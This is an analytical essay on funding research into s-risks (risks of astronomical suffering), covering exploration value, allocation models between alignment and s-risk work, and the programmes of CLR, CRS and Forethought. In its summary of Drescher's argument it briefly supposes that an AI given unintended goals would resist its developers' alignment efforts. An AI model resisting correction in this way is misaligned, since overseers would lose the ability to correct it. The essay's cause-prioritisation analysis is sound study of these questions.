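Exploratory research has paid off before. 80,000 Hours' *Macrostrategy research* credits Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom with pioneering the idea that AI systems might deserve moral consideration while they were looking for neglected issues of enormous scale. Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda. The study of wild animal welfare began in a similar way, when researchers such as the economist Yew-Kwang Ng asked whether it offered an unusually large opportunity to do good. These examples leave out the inquiries that led nowhere, so they don't show how often exploration works.

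### One mechanism or many?

CLR's targeted approach is to pick a mechanism, such as a malicious persona or a failed negotiation, and look for something AI developers could do about it. This makes some of the work easy to test, but if the mechanism turns out not to matter, most of the effort is lost.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) considers a wider range of scenarios. Its *Facing Up to the Worst* covers scenarios from global dictatorship to the mass abuse of artificial beings, and treats what anyone can do about them now as an open question.

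Baumann developed a way to work on many scenarios without predicting which will happen. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risk factors for s-risks*, he borrows the idea of a risk factor from disaster prevention. A risk factor makes a disaster more likely or more severe without being a disaster itself. For example, poor governance doesn't cause earthquakes, but it can delay rescue efforts.

Factors that increase s-risks include advanced technology, political polarisation, malevolent people in power and a lack of effort to prevent the worst outcomes. These factors can reinforce one another. Polarisation may help a malevolent person win power, that person's dictatorship would probably obstruct prevention, and advanced technology would multiply the harm. Favourable conditions can also limit the harm from a single bad factor. For example, a cruel dictator who can't settle space can cause suffering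 only on Earth.

When risk factors multiply each other, a large cut to one can reduce the risk more than small cuts to all of them. Suppose the risk is proportional to the product of three factors, each at level 10. Removing two points from each factor lowers the product from 1,000 to 512 (8 × 8 × 8), while removing six points from just one lowers it to 400 (4 × 10 × 10). Some supporters of the broad approach conclude that it is best to keep every factor at a fairly safe level instead of trying to eliminate one, but this is true only if further cuts to the same factor become harder. They probably do, since the easy measures run out, but nobody seems to have estimated how much harder they get.

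A related approach is to pursue aims that people with different moral views already share, such as cooperation between rivals, safeguards against malevolent leaders and greater concern for suffering. People who prioritise preventing extinction can support all of these. Progress on such aims is also easier to measure than reductions in astronomical suffering, which makes it easier to stay motivated, because a person who prevents an s-risk may never see evidence of having done so. The drawback is that work can improve a convenient measure without reducing s-risks. For example, a campaign might reduce polarisation for decades without affecting whatever would have led to an s-risk.

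Widely shared aims also tend to have more funding already. An extra $1 million would have increased targeted s-risk work in 2025 by about 40%, but it is only 0.1% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety in 2026.

The broad approach still requires studying scenarios. Whether polarisation matters more than the theft of AI models, for example, depends on which scenarios are likely and how each factor contributes to them. Somebody who works on risk factors without considering these questions is relying on unstated guesses about the answers.

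### Who does this work now?

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls its work in this area strategic readiness. CLR says it develops ways to decide when and how to intervene on s-risks, studies how interventions could backfire, and watches for signs that it is time to act. Much of this work is unpublished. In 2025 it mainly supported the persona and SPI agendas, so it has checked existing plans more than it has searched for new ones. CLR hoped to hire one researcher in 2026 to continue it.

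The Center on Long-Term Risk did not include strategic readiness when it listed its research streams in summer 2026. Of its eight research fellows that summer, six worked on personas, one on SPIs, and one, Cadence James, on s-risk macrostrategy.

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research Affiliates Program* (2026) describes the programme with the most room for exploration. The programme started in June and had four affiliates by November. CLR employs them on renewable one-year contracts, lets them choose their own research focus and reviews their progress every quarter. John Massey works on various topics, including macrostrategy and challenges to existing interventions. Matthew Hampton also works on macrostrategy. Niki Dupuis connects CLR's theories to concrete accounts of how the transition to superintelligence might go. James Faville tries to clear up confusions about AI conflict and about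 acausal interactions, in which agents that can't communicate still take account of each other's reasoning.

The programme invites new agendas outside CLR's current focus, but its main interest is s-risks from advanced AI, especially those caused deliberately. An applicant proposing to study wildlife on other planets or suffering in computer games would probably need an unusually strong case.

The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) mostly offers an introduction to s-risks. It ran a free six-week online fellowship from February 2026 and, in *Announcing a New S-Risk Introductory Fellowship*, promised a broader curriculum than that of the Center on Long-Term Risk's equivalent. *S-risk Introductory Fellowship* lists a workload of three to four hours a week and includes institutional change among the topics. CRS told applicants that they could legitimately conclude that s-risks are too unlikely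 or too intractable to be a top priority. CRS's *Intro to Suffering-Focused Ethics* describes a second course, held in July and August, with about 50 to 60 places and one week on large-scale risks.

These courses may produce future researchers, but 18 to 24 hours of reading and discussion won't establish how likely any scenario is. Exploratory s-risk research in 2026 probably amounted to the equivalent of only a few people working full-time. 80,000 Hours thinks just dozens of people do AI-related macrostrategy of any kind.

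### What is exploration worth?

Suppose a funder has $10 million for s-risk work and spends $1 million of it on exploration. There is a 10% chance that the research finds an option five times as effective as ordinary spending, and the funder would then move the remaining $9 million to it. Each of those dollars would do the work of five, a gain of four. The expected gain is

0.10 × 4 × $9 million = $3.6 million

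of ordinary spending, compared with a cost of $1 million. Exploration breaks even when the probability of success, *p*, satisfies *p* × 4 × 9 = 1, which is about 2.8%.

All of these numbers are invented, and small changes can remove the benefit:

| Change to the example | Expected gain | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.6m | 2.8% |
| The new option is only twice as effective | $0.9m | 11.1% |
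| The new option can use only $2m | $0.8m | 12.5% |
| Results arrive after the funder has spent half of the $9m | $1.8m | 5.6% |
| The research is equally likely to recommend something useless, and the funder believes it | $2.7m | 3.7% |
| The research is equally likely to recommend something that does three times as much harm as ordinary work does good | $0 | Never breaks even |

The size of the budget matters too. Targeted s-risk work received about $2.4 million in 2025. If exploration still cost $1 million, only $1.4 million would be left to redirect, and the expected gain would be $0.56 million, less than the cost. A large search is therefore hard to justify at the field's present size unless other donors would act on the results. Smaller projects are easier to justify, such as funding a research fellow for a summer. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Research Fellowship* usually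 pays £4,925 a month in London, and the center's *Work with us* says the fellowship lasts eight weeks. That comes to about $12,000 in salary per fellow, plus supervision and office space.

Whether a 10% chance of success is realistic may depend on how far the research has developed. In Rozendal, Shovelain and Kristoffersson's model, research on a subject starts slowly because the concepts are vague and nobody has separated the questions from one another. It speeds up as each answer leads to better questions, then slows again once people have answered the big questions or found them intractable. If exploratory s-risk research is still at the beginning, the first $1 million may mostly go towards clarifying the questions.

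Their model also suggests that this kind of research makes sense when people agree on a goal and are unlikely to change it, but don't know how to achieve it. S-risk researchers fit that description fairly well. Rozendal and his co-authors were writing about existential risk in general, and they also used the article to argue for founding their own strategy research organisation, so they had an interest in the conclusion.

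The example leaves out one benefit. Exploration might show that something the funder already supports is useless or harmful, and stopping it would be valuable even if the research found nothing better.

### Can anyone predict effects on the far future?

The most general objection comes from DiGiovanni, who leads CLR's work on SPIs and argues that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on the basis of all their consequences. In DiGiovanni's view, justifying such a preference requires some reason to think that a better-informed and more capable version of oneself would expect more good from the preferred action. DiGiovanni argues that people have no such reason because their understanding of the consequences is too coarse, given how much depends on superintelligence, space settlement and considerations that nobody has thought of yet.

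Suppose project A does five units more good than project B on one set of reasonable assumptions, and three units less on another. If the choice between the assumptions is arbitrary, DiGiovanni would call the projects incomparable, which is different from equally good. If they were equally good, a small improvement to A would make it the better choice. But here a small improvement would still leave A worse than B on the second set of assumptions, so the projects would remain incomparable.

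One common reply is that unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out. DiGiovanni answers that discovering a new consideration should change what people expect of the undiscovered ones, so good and bad effects can no longer be assumed equally likely. Another reply is that people manage well in everyday life without precise models. He responds that in everyday life they understand the mechanisms or have a record of success, whereas new considerations have overturned past plans to improve the whole future.

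*A case for ignoring unawareness* accepts that some probabilities are imprecise, but argues that people can coherently set the problem aside and favour simple, robust arguments. By that standard, keeping cruel people away from unchecked power looks better than an intervention that depends on a long chain of claims about how AIs will bargain. The standard is useful even for people who reject DiGiovanni's conclusion, although a simple argument can still be wrong.

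Another option is to set aside the consequences people are clueless about and decide based on the rest. In *Bracketing Cluelessness* (2025), Kollin, Clifton, DiGiovanni and Macé argue that this approach favours helping beings in the near term over trying to shape the long-term future. That would count against most s-risk work, including work by their employer, the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The objection applies equally to exploration, alignment research and efforts to prevent extinction. It applies to exploration because new information changes what people do, and the distant effects of those changes are also hard to foresee. Somebody who fully accepts the argument has no reason based on total consequences to fund any of this work, though they could still act on other values, such as compassion. Anyone only partly persuaded has a reason to find out how often new considerations reverse old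 conclusions. If reversals become rarer as research continues, it is reasonable to be more confident in the conclusions.

### Backfire and dangerous findings

Exploration could also lead people to cause harm, a danger CLR already recognises in its work on SPIs. Rozendal and colleagues think strategy research is less likely to cause harm directly, because its recommendations are general and there is time to correct mistakes before anyone acts on them. That is less true when a funder is ready to move $9 million than when people discuss a report for years.

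A separate review would help. In the last row of the table, good and harmful recommendations are equally likely and their effects cancel out. If independent reviewers caught four-fifths of the harmful recommendations but wrongly rejected a fifth of the good ones, the expected gain would rise from zero to $2.16 million, less the cost of the review. The reviewers need to be people who would be happy to find a flaw, so they probably shouldn't be the researchers who made the discovery.

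Some findings could be dangerous to publish, a problem known as an information hazard. A detailed account of how to make a threat of mass suffering credible could help an extortionist, and it might also end up in the training data of future AIs. But outsiders can't correct unpublished research or build on it, and donors have to take its value largely on trust. CLR's strategic readiness work already has this problem.

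A sensible compromise is to publish probabilities, risk factors and precautions, and show details of the most dangerous mechanisms only to reviewers. Researchers should agree before they start on who decides what to publish, since people who have just made a striking discovery may not be the best judges. Much exploratory work would raise no such problem, because estimating how likely digital workers are to suffer, for example, doesn't tell anyone how to torture them.

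### Is this Pascal's mugging?

In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, an unarmed stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward tomorrow. The promise is almost certainly false, but the stranger can name a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over the wallet. The Center for Reducing Suffering asks whether some speculative s-risk scenarios resemble Pascal's mugging. It also asks whether most future suffering will come from the most extreme outcomes or from a broader range.

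The answer can depend on numbers that nobody can estimate. Suppose a moderate s-risk has a 1% chance and a severity of 1, while an extreme one has a one-in-a-million chance and a severity of one million. The expected severity is 0.01 for the moderate risk and 1 for the extreme one, so the extreme one takes priority. If the extreme risk's true chance is one in a billion, its expected severity falls to 0.001 and the moderate risk takes priority. People have no reliable sense of the difference between one in a million and one in a billion.

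This is a good reason to distrust some scenarios, but not s-risks as a whole. A funder could set aside any scenario that loses its priority when its probability is cut by a factor of 1,000. The case for exploration also doesn't depend on tiny probabilities, since exploration breaks even at 2.8% in the main example. The mugging problem could still arise if someone claims that a new option is five times as effective. Researchers can check at least part of that claim if the factor of five comes from better prevention, as in scenario B, but the funder should be suspicious if it comes from imagining a worse outcome.

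### Would the results come in time?

80,000 Hours favours having some people look further ahead while others work on the risks already appearing. It considers the objection that speculative questions should wait, because researchers will later know more about how AI is developing and may have AI tools to help them. It replies that nobody knows which risks will turn out to be urgent, and that AI progress is too uneven for anyone to count on automating this research soon.

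This is a persuasive argument for doing some exploration, but it doesn't establish how much. Suppose the funder spends the $9 million evenly over the three years in which its spending can still make a difference. If exploration takes one year, $6 million is left to redirect and the expected gain is $2.4 million. If it takes two years, the gain is only $1.2 million, barely more than the cost. Holding the money back until the results arrive would avoid this, but the funder would lose whatever the money could have achieved in the meantime. People who expect transformative AI soon should therefore prefer projects that last months, on questions where an answer would change a decision already under consideration.

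### Questions that could change a funder's mind

| Question | A way to study it | Result that should move money |
|---|---|---|
| How many serious scenarios are missing? | Ask separate groups to draw up lists without seeing each other's | The lists barely overlap |
| How likely is each pathway? | Ask forecasters outside the field to estimate each step and give reasons | Most of them think an unfunded pathway is ten times as likely as conflict between AIs |
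| Does the worst tail dominate? | Lower the probabilities of extreme outcomes and see which priorities change | A currently funded project depends entirely on one extreme outcome |
| How costly is it to avoid suffering in digital labour and simulations? | Compare designs with and without features that leading theories link to suffering | A cheap precaution exists that a few developers could adopt |
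| Does a measure against one pathway worsen another? | Ask outside reviewers to assess each measure against every pathway | Reviewers expect a funded measure to do more harm than good |
| Which forecasting methods survive surprises? | Test them in fields where new considerations have often overturned plans | No method beats chance in those fields, which would favour near-term work |

DiGiovanni suggests research like that in the last row as useful even to people who don't think they are clueless.

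Researchers can estimate how many scenarios are missing with a simple method biologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one group lists 12 serious scenarios and another lists 10. If eight appear on both lists, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 8 = 15, and the groups have already found 14 of them. If only three appear on both, the estimate is 40, and 21 are still missing. Groups that have read the same essays will list too many of the same scenarios, which makes the estimate too low, so at least one group should come from outside effective altruism.

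Finding nothing can also be informative if the search was good. Suppose a funder thinks there is an 11% chance that a much better option exists, and that a $1 million programme would have a 90% chance of finding it if it does. That gives roughly the 10% chance of success in the main example. If the programme finds nothing, the chance that the option exists falls to about 1.2%, and a second programme wouldn't be worth funding. But the same 10% could come from a one-in-three chance that the option exists and a weak search with only a 30% chance of finding it. If that search fails, there is still about a 26% chance that the option exists, and a second attempt has about an 8% chance of finding it, well above the break-even point. Before paying for a search, a funder should therefore ask how likely it is to find a good option if there is one. One check is whether the same methods, applied to what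 people knew 20 years ago, would have identified risks that people now take seriously.

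## Is the present allocation skewed?

On the narrow count, targeted s-risk work will get $2.8 million in 2026, while Coefficient alone expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety as a whole. Targeted s-risk work would therefore receive about 0.28% of the combined total. People who call this split skewed could mean any of three things.

The present allocation is unequal, and people who call it skewed could mean only that. But inequality isn't a fault in itself. Fire brigades get far more money than astronomers who look for dangerous asteroids, and hardly anyone thinks the two should get the same.

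People who call the allocation skewed could mean that it doesn't match the movement's own moral views. If many effective altruists cared mainly about preventing suffering and almost none of the money reflected this, they could fairly complain that their views were underrepresented.

People who call the allocation skewed could also mean that moving a dollar from general AI safety to s-risk work would do more good. This is a claim about results. If everyone in the movement dismissed s-risks by mistake, the split would match their views perfectly and still waste money.

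Only the complaints about representation and results are criticisms, and they need different evidence.

### A model of the best split

People often start by assuming that returns are logarithmic, which means that each doubling of the resources spent on a problem produces the same amount of progress. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why a research field might work like this. A field might have ten problems that cost $10,000 each to solve, ten that cost $100,000 and ten that cost $1 million, all equally valuable. Solving the cheapest ten costs $100,000 in total, the next ten $1 million and the last ten $10 million. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore buys about the same benefit.

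Returns are still roughly logarithmic even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, they work on 100 problems at once, each 5% harder than the last. After they have spent 1,000 units, extra spending achieves about a quarter of what it did at 200, compared with a fifth if returns were exactly logarithmic.

Now divide a budget of 1 between alignment, which here stands for general AI safety, and targeted s-risk work. Alignment gets a share *a* and targeted work gets *t* = 1 − *a*. Let *b* be the share of total importance that belongs to s-risks. The value of the split is

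(1 − *b*) ln *a* + *b* ln *t*

An extra dollar is worth (1 − *b*)/*a* if it goes to alignment and *b*/*t* if it goes to targeted work. At the best split these values are equal, since otherwise moving a dollar from one to the other would help. This happens when *t* = *b*, so if s-risks have 10% of the importance, targeted work should get 10% of the money.

Overlap changes this. Suppose each alignment dollar also does a fraction *s* of the s-risk work that a targeted dollar does. The total amount of s-risk work is then *t* + *sa*, or 1 − (1 − *s*)*a*. Moving a dollar out of alignment now adds only 1 − *s* to that total, so the condition for the best split becomes

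(1 − *b*)/*a* = *b*(1 − *s*)/(1 − (1 − *s*)*a*)

which simplifies to *a* = (1 − *b*)/(1 − *s*). The table shows what this implies when *b* is 10%. The last column compares the next dollar of targeted work with the next dollar of alignment work at the 2026 split.

| Overlap (*s*) | Best share for targeted work | Value of the next targeted dollar |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | 14.3% | No answer |
| 0% | 10% | 40 times an alignment dollar |
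| 1% | 9.1% | 8 times |
| 5% | 5.3% | 1.9 times |
| 10% | 0% | 0.98 times |

At the best split, s-risk work totals 10% of the budget, and the overlap only changes how much of it comes from alignment work. At *s* = 5%, for example, alignment work supplies 4.7 of those 10 percentage points and targeted work supplies 5.3. Once *s* reaches *b*, alignment work does all the s-risk work worth funding. If *s* is negative, targeted work also has to offset the harm from alignment work. At the 2026 split, an overlap of −5% would make the total negative, because alignment work would do more harm than all the targeted work could undo. The model can't handle a negative total.

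The case for moving money is therefore very strong if there is no overlap, but it disappears if the overlap is 10%. Nobody has measured *s*, and people disagree about whether it is positive. The ratio also depends on what counts as s-risk work. If there is no overlap, counting a quarter of Macroscopic's planned giving as s-risk work cuts the ratio from 40 to about 4.

### What the model leaves out

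A model with logarithmic returns implies that the first dollar in an empty field is infinitely valuable, which can't be right. Cotton-Barratt warns that the model can be inaccurate near the beginning or end of a field, and targeted s-risk work is near the beginning. His argument for whole fields also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the others. If one mechanism accounts for most of the danger, progress may come all at once. Cotton-Barratt argues that the expected benefit of working on one problem of unknown difficulty is also roughly logarithmic, so the model might still be reasonable to use before anyone knows the answer.

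Targeted work can also help alignment. CLR's research on inoculation prompting is an example, since its methods are useful to anyone who trains language models. If each targeted dollar does a fraction *r* of the alignment work of an alignment dollar, the best targeted share becomes

*t* = *b*/(1 − *r*) − *s*(1 − *b*)/(1 − *s*)

With *b* = 10% and *s* = 5%, an *r* of 30% raises the best share from 5.3% to 9.5%. This benefit would shrink if CLR's narrower focus on malevolence made its research less useful to others.

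Whether the allocation is skewed also depends on spending outside the movement. If AI companies and governments spent as much on alignment as effective altruists do, and nobody else worked on s-risks, the movement would have to spend 20% of its own budget on s-risks for them to receive 10% of everyone's combined spending. The figure would be lower if some outside work, such as efforts to prevent dictatorship, also reduced s-risks.

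### How large is *b*?

The probabilities and exchange rates from the comparison with extinction give a rough idea of whether the present allocation is skewed. The table assumes a 10% chance of extinction, a wholly happy future otherwise, and an s-risk that fills the universe with misery. As before, *k* is the weight given to suffering relative to equally intense happiness.

| Chance of the s-risk | *b* at *k* = 1 | *b* at *k* = 10 | *b* at *k* = 100 |
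|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 17% | 52% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 2.0% | 9.9% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 9.2% |

With no overlap, the actual share of 0.28% suits somebody who weighs happiness and suffering equally and puts the chance of such an s-risk slightly above 0.01%. These aren't eccentric views, so the low-probability argument can justify the present split even without overlap. But if the same person put the chance at 0.1%, they should want about seven times the present share, provided the field can use the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, maximising expected utility may give implausible weight to small chances of astronomically good or bad outcomes. That is a reason to distrust the whole table, including the enormous value it gives to avoiding extinction.

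Tractability also affects *b*, because in the model the value of research depends on progress as well as importance. If doubling s-risk research solves a third as large a share of its problem as doubling alignment research does, a 10% share of importance gives a *b* of about 3.6%.

It is harder to argue that s-risks are hundreds of times less tractable. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* starts from a problem that people have a 10% chance of solving if they double the resources spent on it. If returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times less tractable needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same 10% chance. At that level of tractability, targeted s-risk work would have only a 10% chance of success even with spending of about $2.9 billion a year.

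This argument fails if nobody knows how to make progress on the problem. A commenter on the essay argues that raising spending on a COVID vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would have achieved almost nothing, since neither sum could pay for distribution to billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion would have made a real difference. Within s-risk research, CLR has a way to make progress on malicious personas, but research on near misses has little beyond design principles.

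### Drescher's case for putting s-risks first

In *Why are we so complacent about AI hell?*, Dawn Drescher makes the much bolder claim that work on s-risks from AI beats alignment on importance, tractability and neglectedness.

Her argument about importance starts from her own preferences. She would accept one second of extreme suffering only in return for about ten years of extreme bliss, a ratio of 1 to 300 million, though she says the ratio varies a lot between scenarios. She puts the chance of an s-risk between now and shortly after the arrival of superintelligence at 0.1–10%. She thinks a transition with several competing AIs is very likely, and a single coordination failure could start a war.

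At a ratio of 300 million, *b* is almost 100% whatever the probability. Few people share that ratio, but Drescher says the case may hold even for people who give somewhat more weight to happiness. Her probabilities support this if the s-risk fills the universe with misery. With *k* = 1 and a 10% chance of extinction, *b* is then between 2% and 67%. But a war between AIs might make only a small part of the future miserable. If that part were 1% of an otherwise happy universe, *b* would fall to between 0.02% and 2%, a range that includes the present share of the money.

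Drescher argues that preventing conflict is more tractable than alignment. In her view, developers working on alignment try to give an AI one of a tiny set of possible goals, and an AI with any other goal has reason to resist them, whereas every AI can gain from preventing conflict. She compares the solution to escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised. This lets two people who don't trust each other trade instead of fighting, whatever they each value. Researchers could publish such solutions now, so that future AIs learn them from their training data and can use them to coordinate. Like Althaus and Gloor, Drescher thinks avoiding the worst outcomes is easier than reaching an ideal one.

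Readers raised a serious objection when they asked why AIs would need human help to find a solution that benefits all of them. CLR expects sufficiently capable AIs to adopt safe Pareto improvements unaided in most cases, so its research can matter only in the rest. Escrow also works because somebody enforces it, and AIs of similar power may have no such authority above them. The worst outcomes do seem to be a small part of the possibilities, but if they are unlikely anyway, more effort can't make them much less likely.

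Drescher's strongest claim is that s-risk research is neglected, and she understates it. She estimated that about a tenth as many people work on s-risks as on alignment, but figures from 80,000 Hours and CLR suggest a twentieth or a fiftieth. She would prefer people from outside both fields to join s-risk research and tells alignment researchers with promising ideas to carry on, so even on her view the main problem is where new people go.

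### Does the split match the movement's moral views?

Chi often meets people whose stated views seem to imply more concern about s-risks than they have. This observation comes from conversations, and nobody seems to have surveyed effective altruists closely enough to compare their exchange rates with their spending. Chi also argues that moral uncertainty and preference utilitarianism, the view that the good consists in satisfying preferences, both support a larger focus on s-risks.

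The model at least shows how such a survey could inform the split. Suppose a moral parliament represents the movement's views and treats the total stakes as equally large under each view. With logarithmic returns and no overlap, the best share for targeted work is then the average of the *b* values, weighted by seats. If people with a *b* of 1% hold 90% of the seats and people with a *b* of 80% hold the other 10%, targeted work gets 8.9%.

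A small minority is enough to make the present share look low. If 1% of the seats went to people with a *b* of 80%, and everyone else had a *b* of 0.2%, the parliament would spend 1.0% on targeted work, more than three times the actual share. But an overlap of 1% would remove most of the apparent shortfall, because alignment work would already supply about as much s-risk work as the parliament would fund.

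The stakes could also be compared directly across views instead of being treated as equal, but the result would then depend on whether happiness or suffering is assumed to have the same value on every view. It is also unclear whose views should count. Most of the money comes from a few donors, who haven't promised to spend it in proportion to anyone else's opinions.

Besides dividing a budget, bargaining can make both sides better off. Suppose two equally large groups have $1 million each. Each could fund a project worth 10 units on its own values and nothing on the other's. Or both could fund projects worth 7 units to each group per $1 million, such as stopping any one person from gaining unchecked control of AI. Each group would then get 14 units instead of 10. Part of the right response to the skew may therefore be to fund projects that both sides like, even though these would not appear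 in the narrow count.

Gloor adds an argument for people who reject suffering-focused values. Parents who want many children have a responsibility to take reasonable precautions so that no child ends up predictably unhappy. He thinks people who want to fill the universe with happy lives likewise owe others reasonable precautions against filling part of it with misery. This supports a minimum level of s-risk work but doesn't establish whether that minimum is 0.28% or 10%.

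### Could alignment researchers do it?

The people who founded s-risk research chose the subject because of their values. According to Gloor, they had no particular reason to be good at it, apart from strong motivation. He thinks the most promising ways to reduce s-risks require understanding how advanced AI systems work and how developers train them, which alignment researchers study. He therefore argues that some alignment researchers have a comparative advantage in this work, especially those who also think about large-scale strategy.

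Comparative advantage depends on how much of one kind of work a person gives up to do another. Suppose an alignment researcher can produce 10 units of alignment work a year or 6 units of s-risk work, while an s-risk specialist can produce 4 units of either. The alignment researcher is better at both, but gives up about 1.7 units of alignment work for each unit of s-risk work, while the specialist gives up only 1. The specialist should therefore do the s-risk research. If the alignment researcher could produce 12 units of s-risk work, they would give up only about 0.8 units of alignment work for each one, and they should do the s-risk research instead.

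Gloor recognises that these opportunity costs matter. He also thinks it may be too early for some safeguards, since researchers don't yet know what the most powerful systems will look like. He is partly asking alignment researchers to watch for opportunities and act when one appears, and he thinks those who already have concrete ideas about s-risks have the clearest comparative advantage. He wrote before CLR began its experiments on model personas, which have since given s-risk researchers some of the skills he thought they lacked.

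The argument is most convincing for small amounts of attention. If 1,000 alignment researchers each spent 2% of their time on s-risks, they would add the equivalent of 20 full-time people, about as many as CLR and CRS would have together. This would raise *s* in the model. On a budget of $1 billion, raising the overlap from 1% to 5% would be worth the same as $40 million of targeted work. Nobody has shown that alignment researchers could achieve this, but if they can, it might be the cheapest way to correct the skew. They would still need targeted research to know what to look for.

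### Is the shortage one of money or people?

A field may deserve more money but be unable to spend it well. In mid-2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that progress on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) was "bottlenecked by our very limited capacity". It responded with a four-week online course in August, requiring five to seven hours of work a week, for people who know subjects such as game theory, economics or formal philosophy. It planned to hire SPI researchers and wanted to use the course to see who might suit the role. It also offered an optional paid project the week after the course.

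This suggests that the immediate shortage is of people who already understand the subject. An organisation that lacked only money would advertise jobs or appeal to donors, and have less reason to teach the basics first. Supervision also seems scarce, since the one summer fellow working on SPIs had a mentor from outside the organisation. Persona research can take on new people more easily. In the first half of 2026, the Center on Long-Term Risk supervised 15 part-time trainees on three persona projects through SPAR, an outside mentoring programme.

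Money still matters, since new researchers need salaries and potential supervisors need a career to stay in. Forethought, a non-profit in a neighbouring field, studies how to navigate the transition to superintelligent AI. Its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) describes a strong pool of applicants, so generalist researchers on unusual questions about the future evidently exist. It also warns that a lack of funding might force Forethought to hire fewer researchers than it should. Forethought budgeted $4.1 million for about 13 full-time posts in 2026, or $5.1 million for 16 if it could expand.

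At Forethought's cost of about $320,000 per post, 10% of a $1 billion budget would pay for more than 300 people to do targeted s-risk work. To reach that size from 20 people, the field would need to double every year for four years. Even 1% would pay for about 30 people. If 10% is the best share, funding should therefore grow towards it gradually, and the sensible increase for next year is probably a few million dollars. Much more than that would either sit unspent or go to people whom nobody has time to supervise.

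Low capacity can also result from past neglect. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) says that donors who worried about AI takeover once had almost nowhere to give outside the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Years of basic research and new organisations changed that. The same could happen with s-risks, but alignment is a favourable example, because people rarely remember the fields that stayed small. Alignment also took years to grow, which is a problem if superintelligence arrives before s-risk research can do the same.

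Weak feedback makes growth riskier, since funders could support useless projects for a long time. In the model without overlap, this doesn't change the best targeted share, because even if half of all targeted spending achieves nothing, doubling the budget still doubles the useful half. With overlap, the same waste means that a dollar of alignment work that achieved 5% as much as a targeted dollar now achieves 10% as much, and with *b* = 10% the best targeted share falls from 5.3% to zero. Weak feedback is therefore a stronger objection to growth for people who think alignment work already helps.

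### From survival to the quality of the future

Since 2025, some prominent longtermists have argued for improving the future as well as ensuring survival. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) distinguishes Surviving (avoiding near-term catastrophes such as extinction or permanent disempowerment) from Flourishing (improving the future if humanity avoids them). He gives an example in which humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and, if it does, a future worth 10% of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best feasible value (20% × 10%), while making the future after survival as good as feasible would add 72% (80% × 90%), or 36 times as much.

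MacAskill says that this is compatible with work on s-risks, which might be the top priority depending on a person's values and their views about tractability. But his series is mostly about making good futures better, and that focus can push s-risks aside. Suppose humanity survives and there is a 0.1% chance of a universe full of misery. Removing that chance adds about 0.1% of the best feasible value at *k* = 1 and about 10% at *k* = 100, while closing the gap between an average future and the best one adds 90%. For most upside-focused people, s-risks would be a minor part of Flourishing.

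The formal version in Forethought's supplement multiplies the chance of survival by the average value of the future if we survive. Forethought assumes that this average is positive, and so that survival is worth protecting, which some downside-focused people would dispute. It also argues that preventing a catastrophe may be worth less than it seems, because worlds that need saving are probably badly run. In its example, the average value of a future falls from 10% to 1.9% once people learn that they prevented a catastrophe. Forethought's rough guess is that work on Flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than work on Surviving and less tractable by about the same factor. It thinks its case is most likely to fail on tractability.

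Interest in power concentration has grown at the same time. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, suggests several reasons. Alignment looks more promising than it once did, because language models understand human instructions fairly well. AI progress has been fast but gradual, which gives ambitious people time to plan a takeover. She also thinks US governance is worse than people expected at this stage of AI development. But she worries that longtermists may partly be following a trend, since fear of dictatorship has much wider public appeal than fear of extinction.

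In a comment on the essay, MacAskill, like Gloor, says that AI safety mainly affects who settles space, not whether anyone does. He estimates a less than 1% chance that something before 2100 will permanently stop life from Earth from spreading to the stars. He also estimates that effective altruists and AI safety funders spend 10 to 100 times as much on AI safety as on preventing extreme concentrations of human power, after adjusting for quality. If he is right, s-risks are one of several subjects that are neglected relative to AI safety.

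This shift helps s-risk work where the topics overlap. Safeguards against AI-enabled coups would also keep cruel people from controlling an obedient AI. Forethought's plans include research on AI character, digital rights and space governance, each of which bears on at least one way an s-risk could happen. People who once dismissed every risk except extinction may also be more willing to listen to arguments about bad futures.

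But the shift competes with s-risk work for money and for the same small group of generalist researchers. Forethought's baseline budget for 2026 is already larger than the whole narrow count. Its priorities also differ. MacAskill asked people at the February 2026 summit to rank nine causes, and the 16 who replied put AI-enabled concentration of human power first. AI wellbeing and rights came seventh, acausal trade eighth and space governance last. The list didn't include s-risks. Hutchinson doubts that concern about s-risks explains the new interest in power, because she thinks the strongest arguments for s-risks concern alignment rather than human rulers. A self-selected sample of 16 can't represent the field, but the ranking suggests that attention to power won't automatically spread to suffering in digital minds or on other planets.

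Maxime Riché, one of the CLR researchers who tested inoculation prompting, has proposed a more radical reason to care less about survival. According to his existence neutrality hypothesis, little value is lost if humanity never settles space, because other civilisations would take most of the same resources and use them about as well. He estimates that they would recover 84% of the resources and conservatively guesses that they would create 90% as much value per unit. They would therefore replace roughly 75% of the value, so extinction would lose only about a quarter of what people usually suppose.

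Both figures are uncertain. The 84% depends on evidential decision theory, which treats a person's choice as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will do. Riché calls the comparison of values speculative, and his 80% range for it runs from a quarter as much value to twice as much. Forethought is less confident about the resources and gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe in humanity's absence.

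If the hypothesis is right, it weakens the case for preventing extinction from pandemics and nuclear war much more than the case for alignment. A pandemic that killed everyone would leave other civilisations free to settle the stars, but a misaligned AI might settle them first. In the earlier table, with a 0.1% chance of an s-risk and *k* = 1, *b* would rise from 2.0% to 7.4% if all the extinction risk came from pandemics and nuclear war, but would hardly change if the risk came from an AI that would settle space itself.

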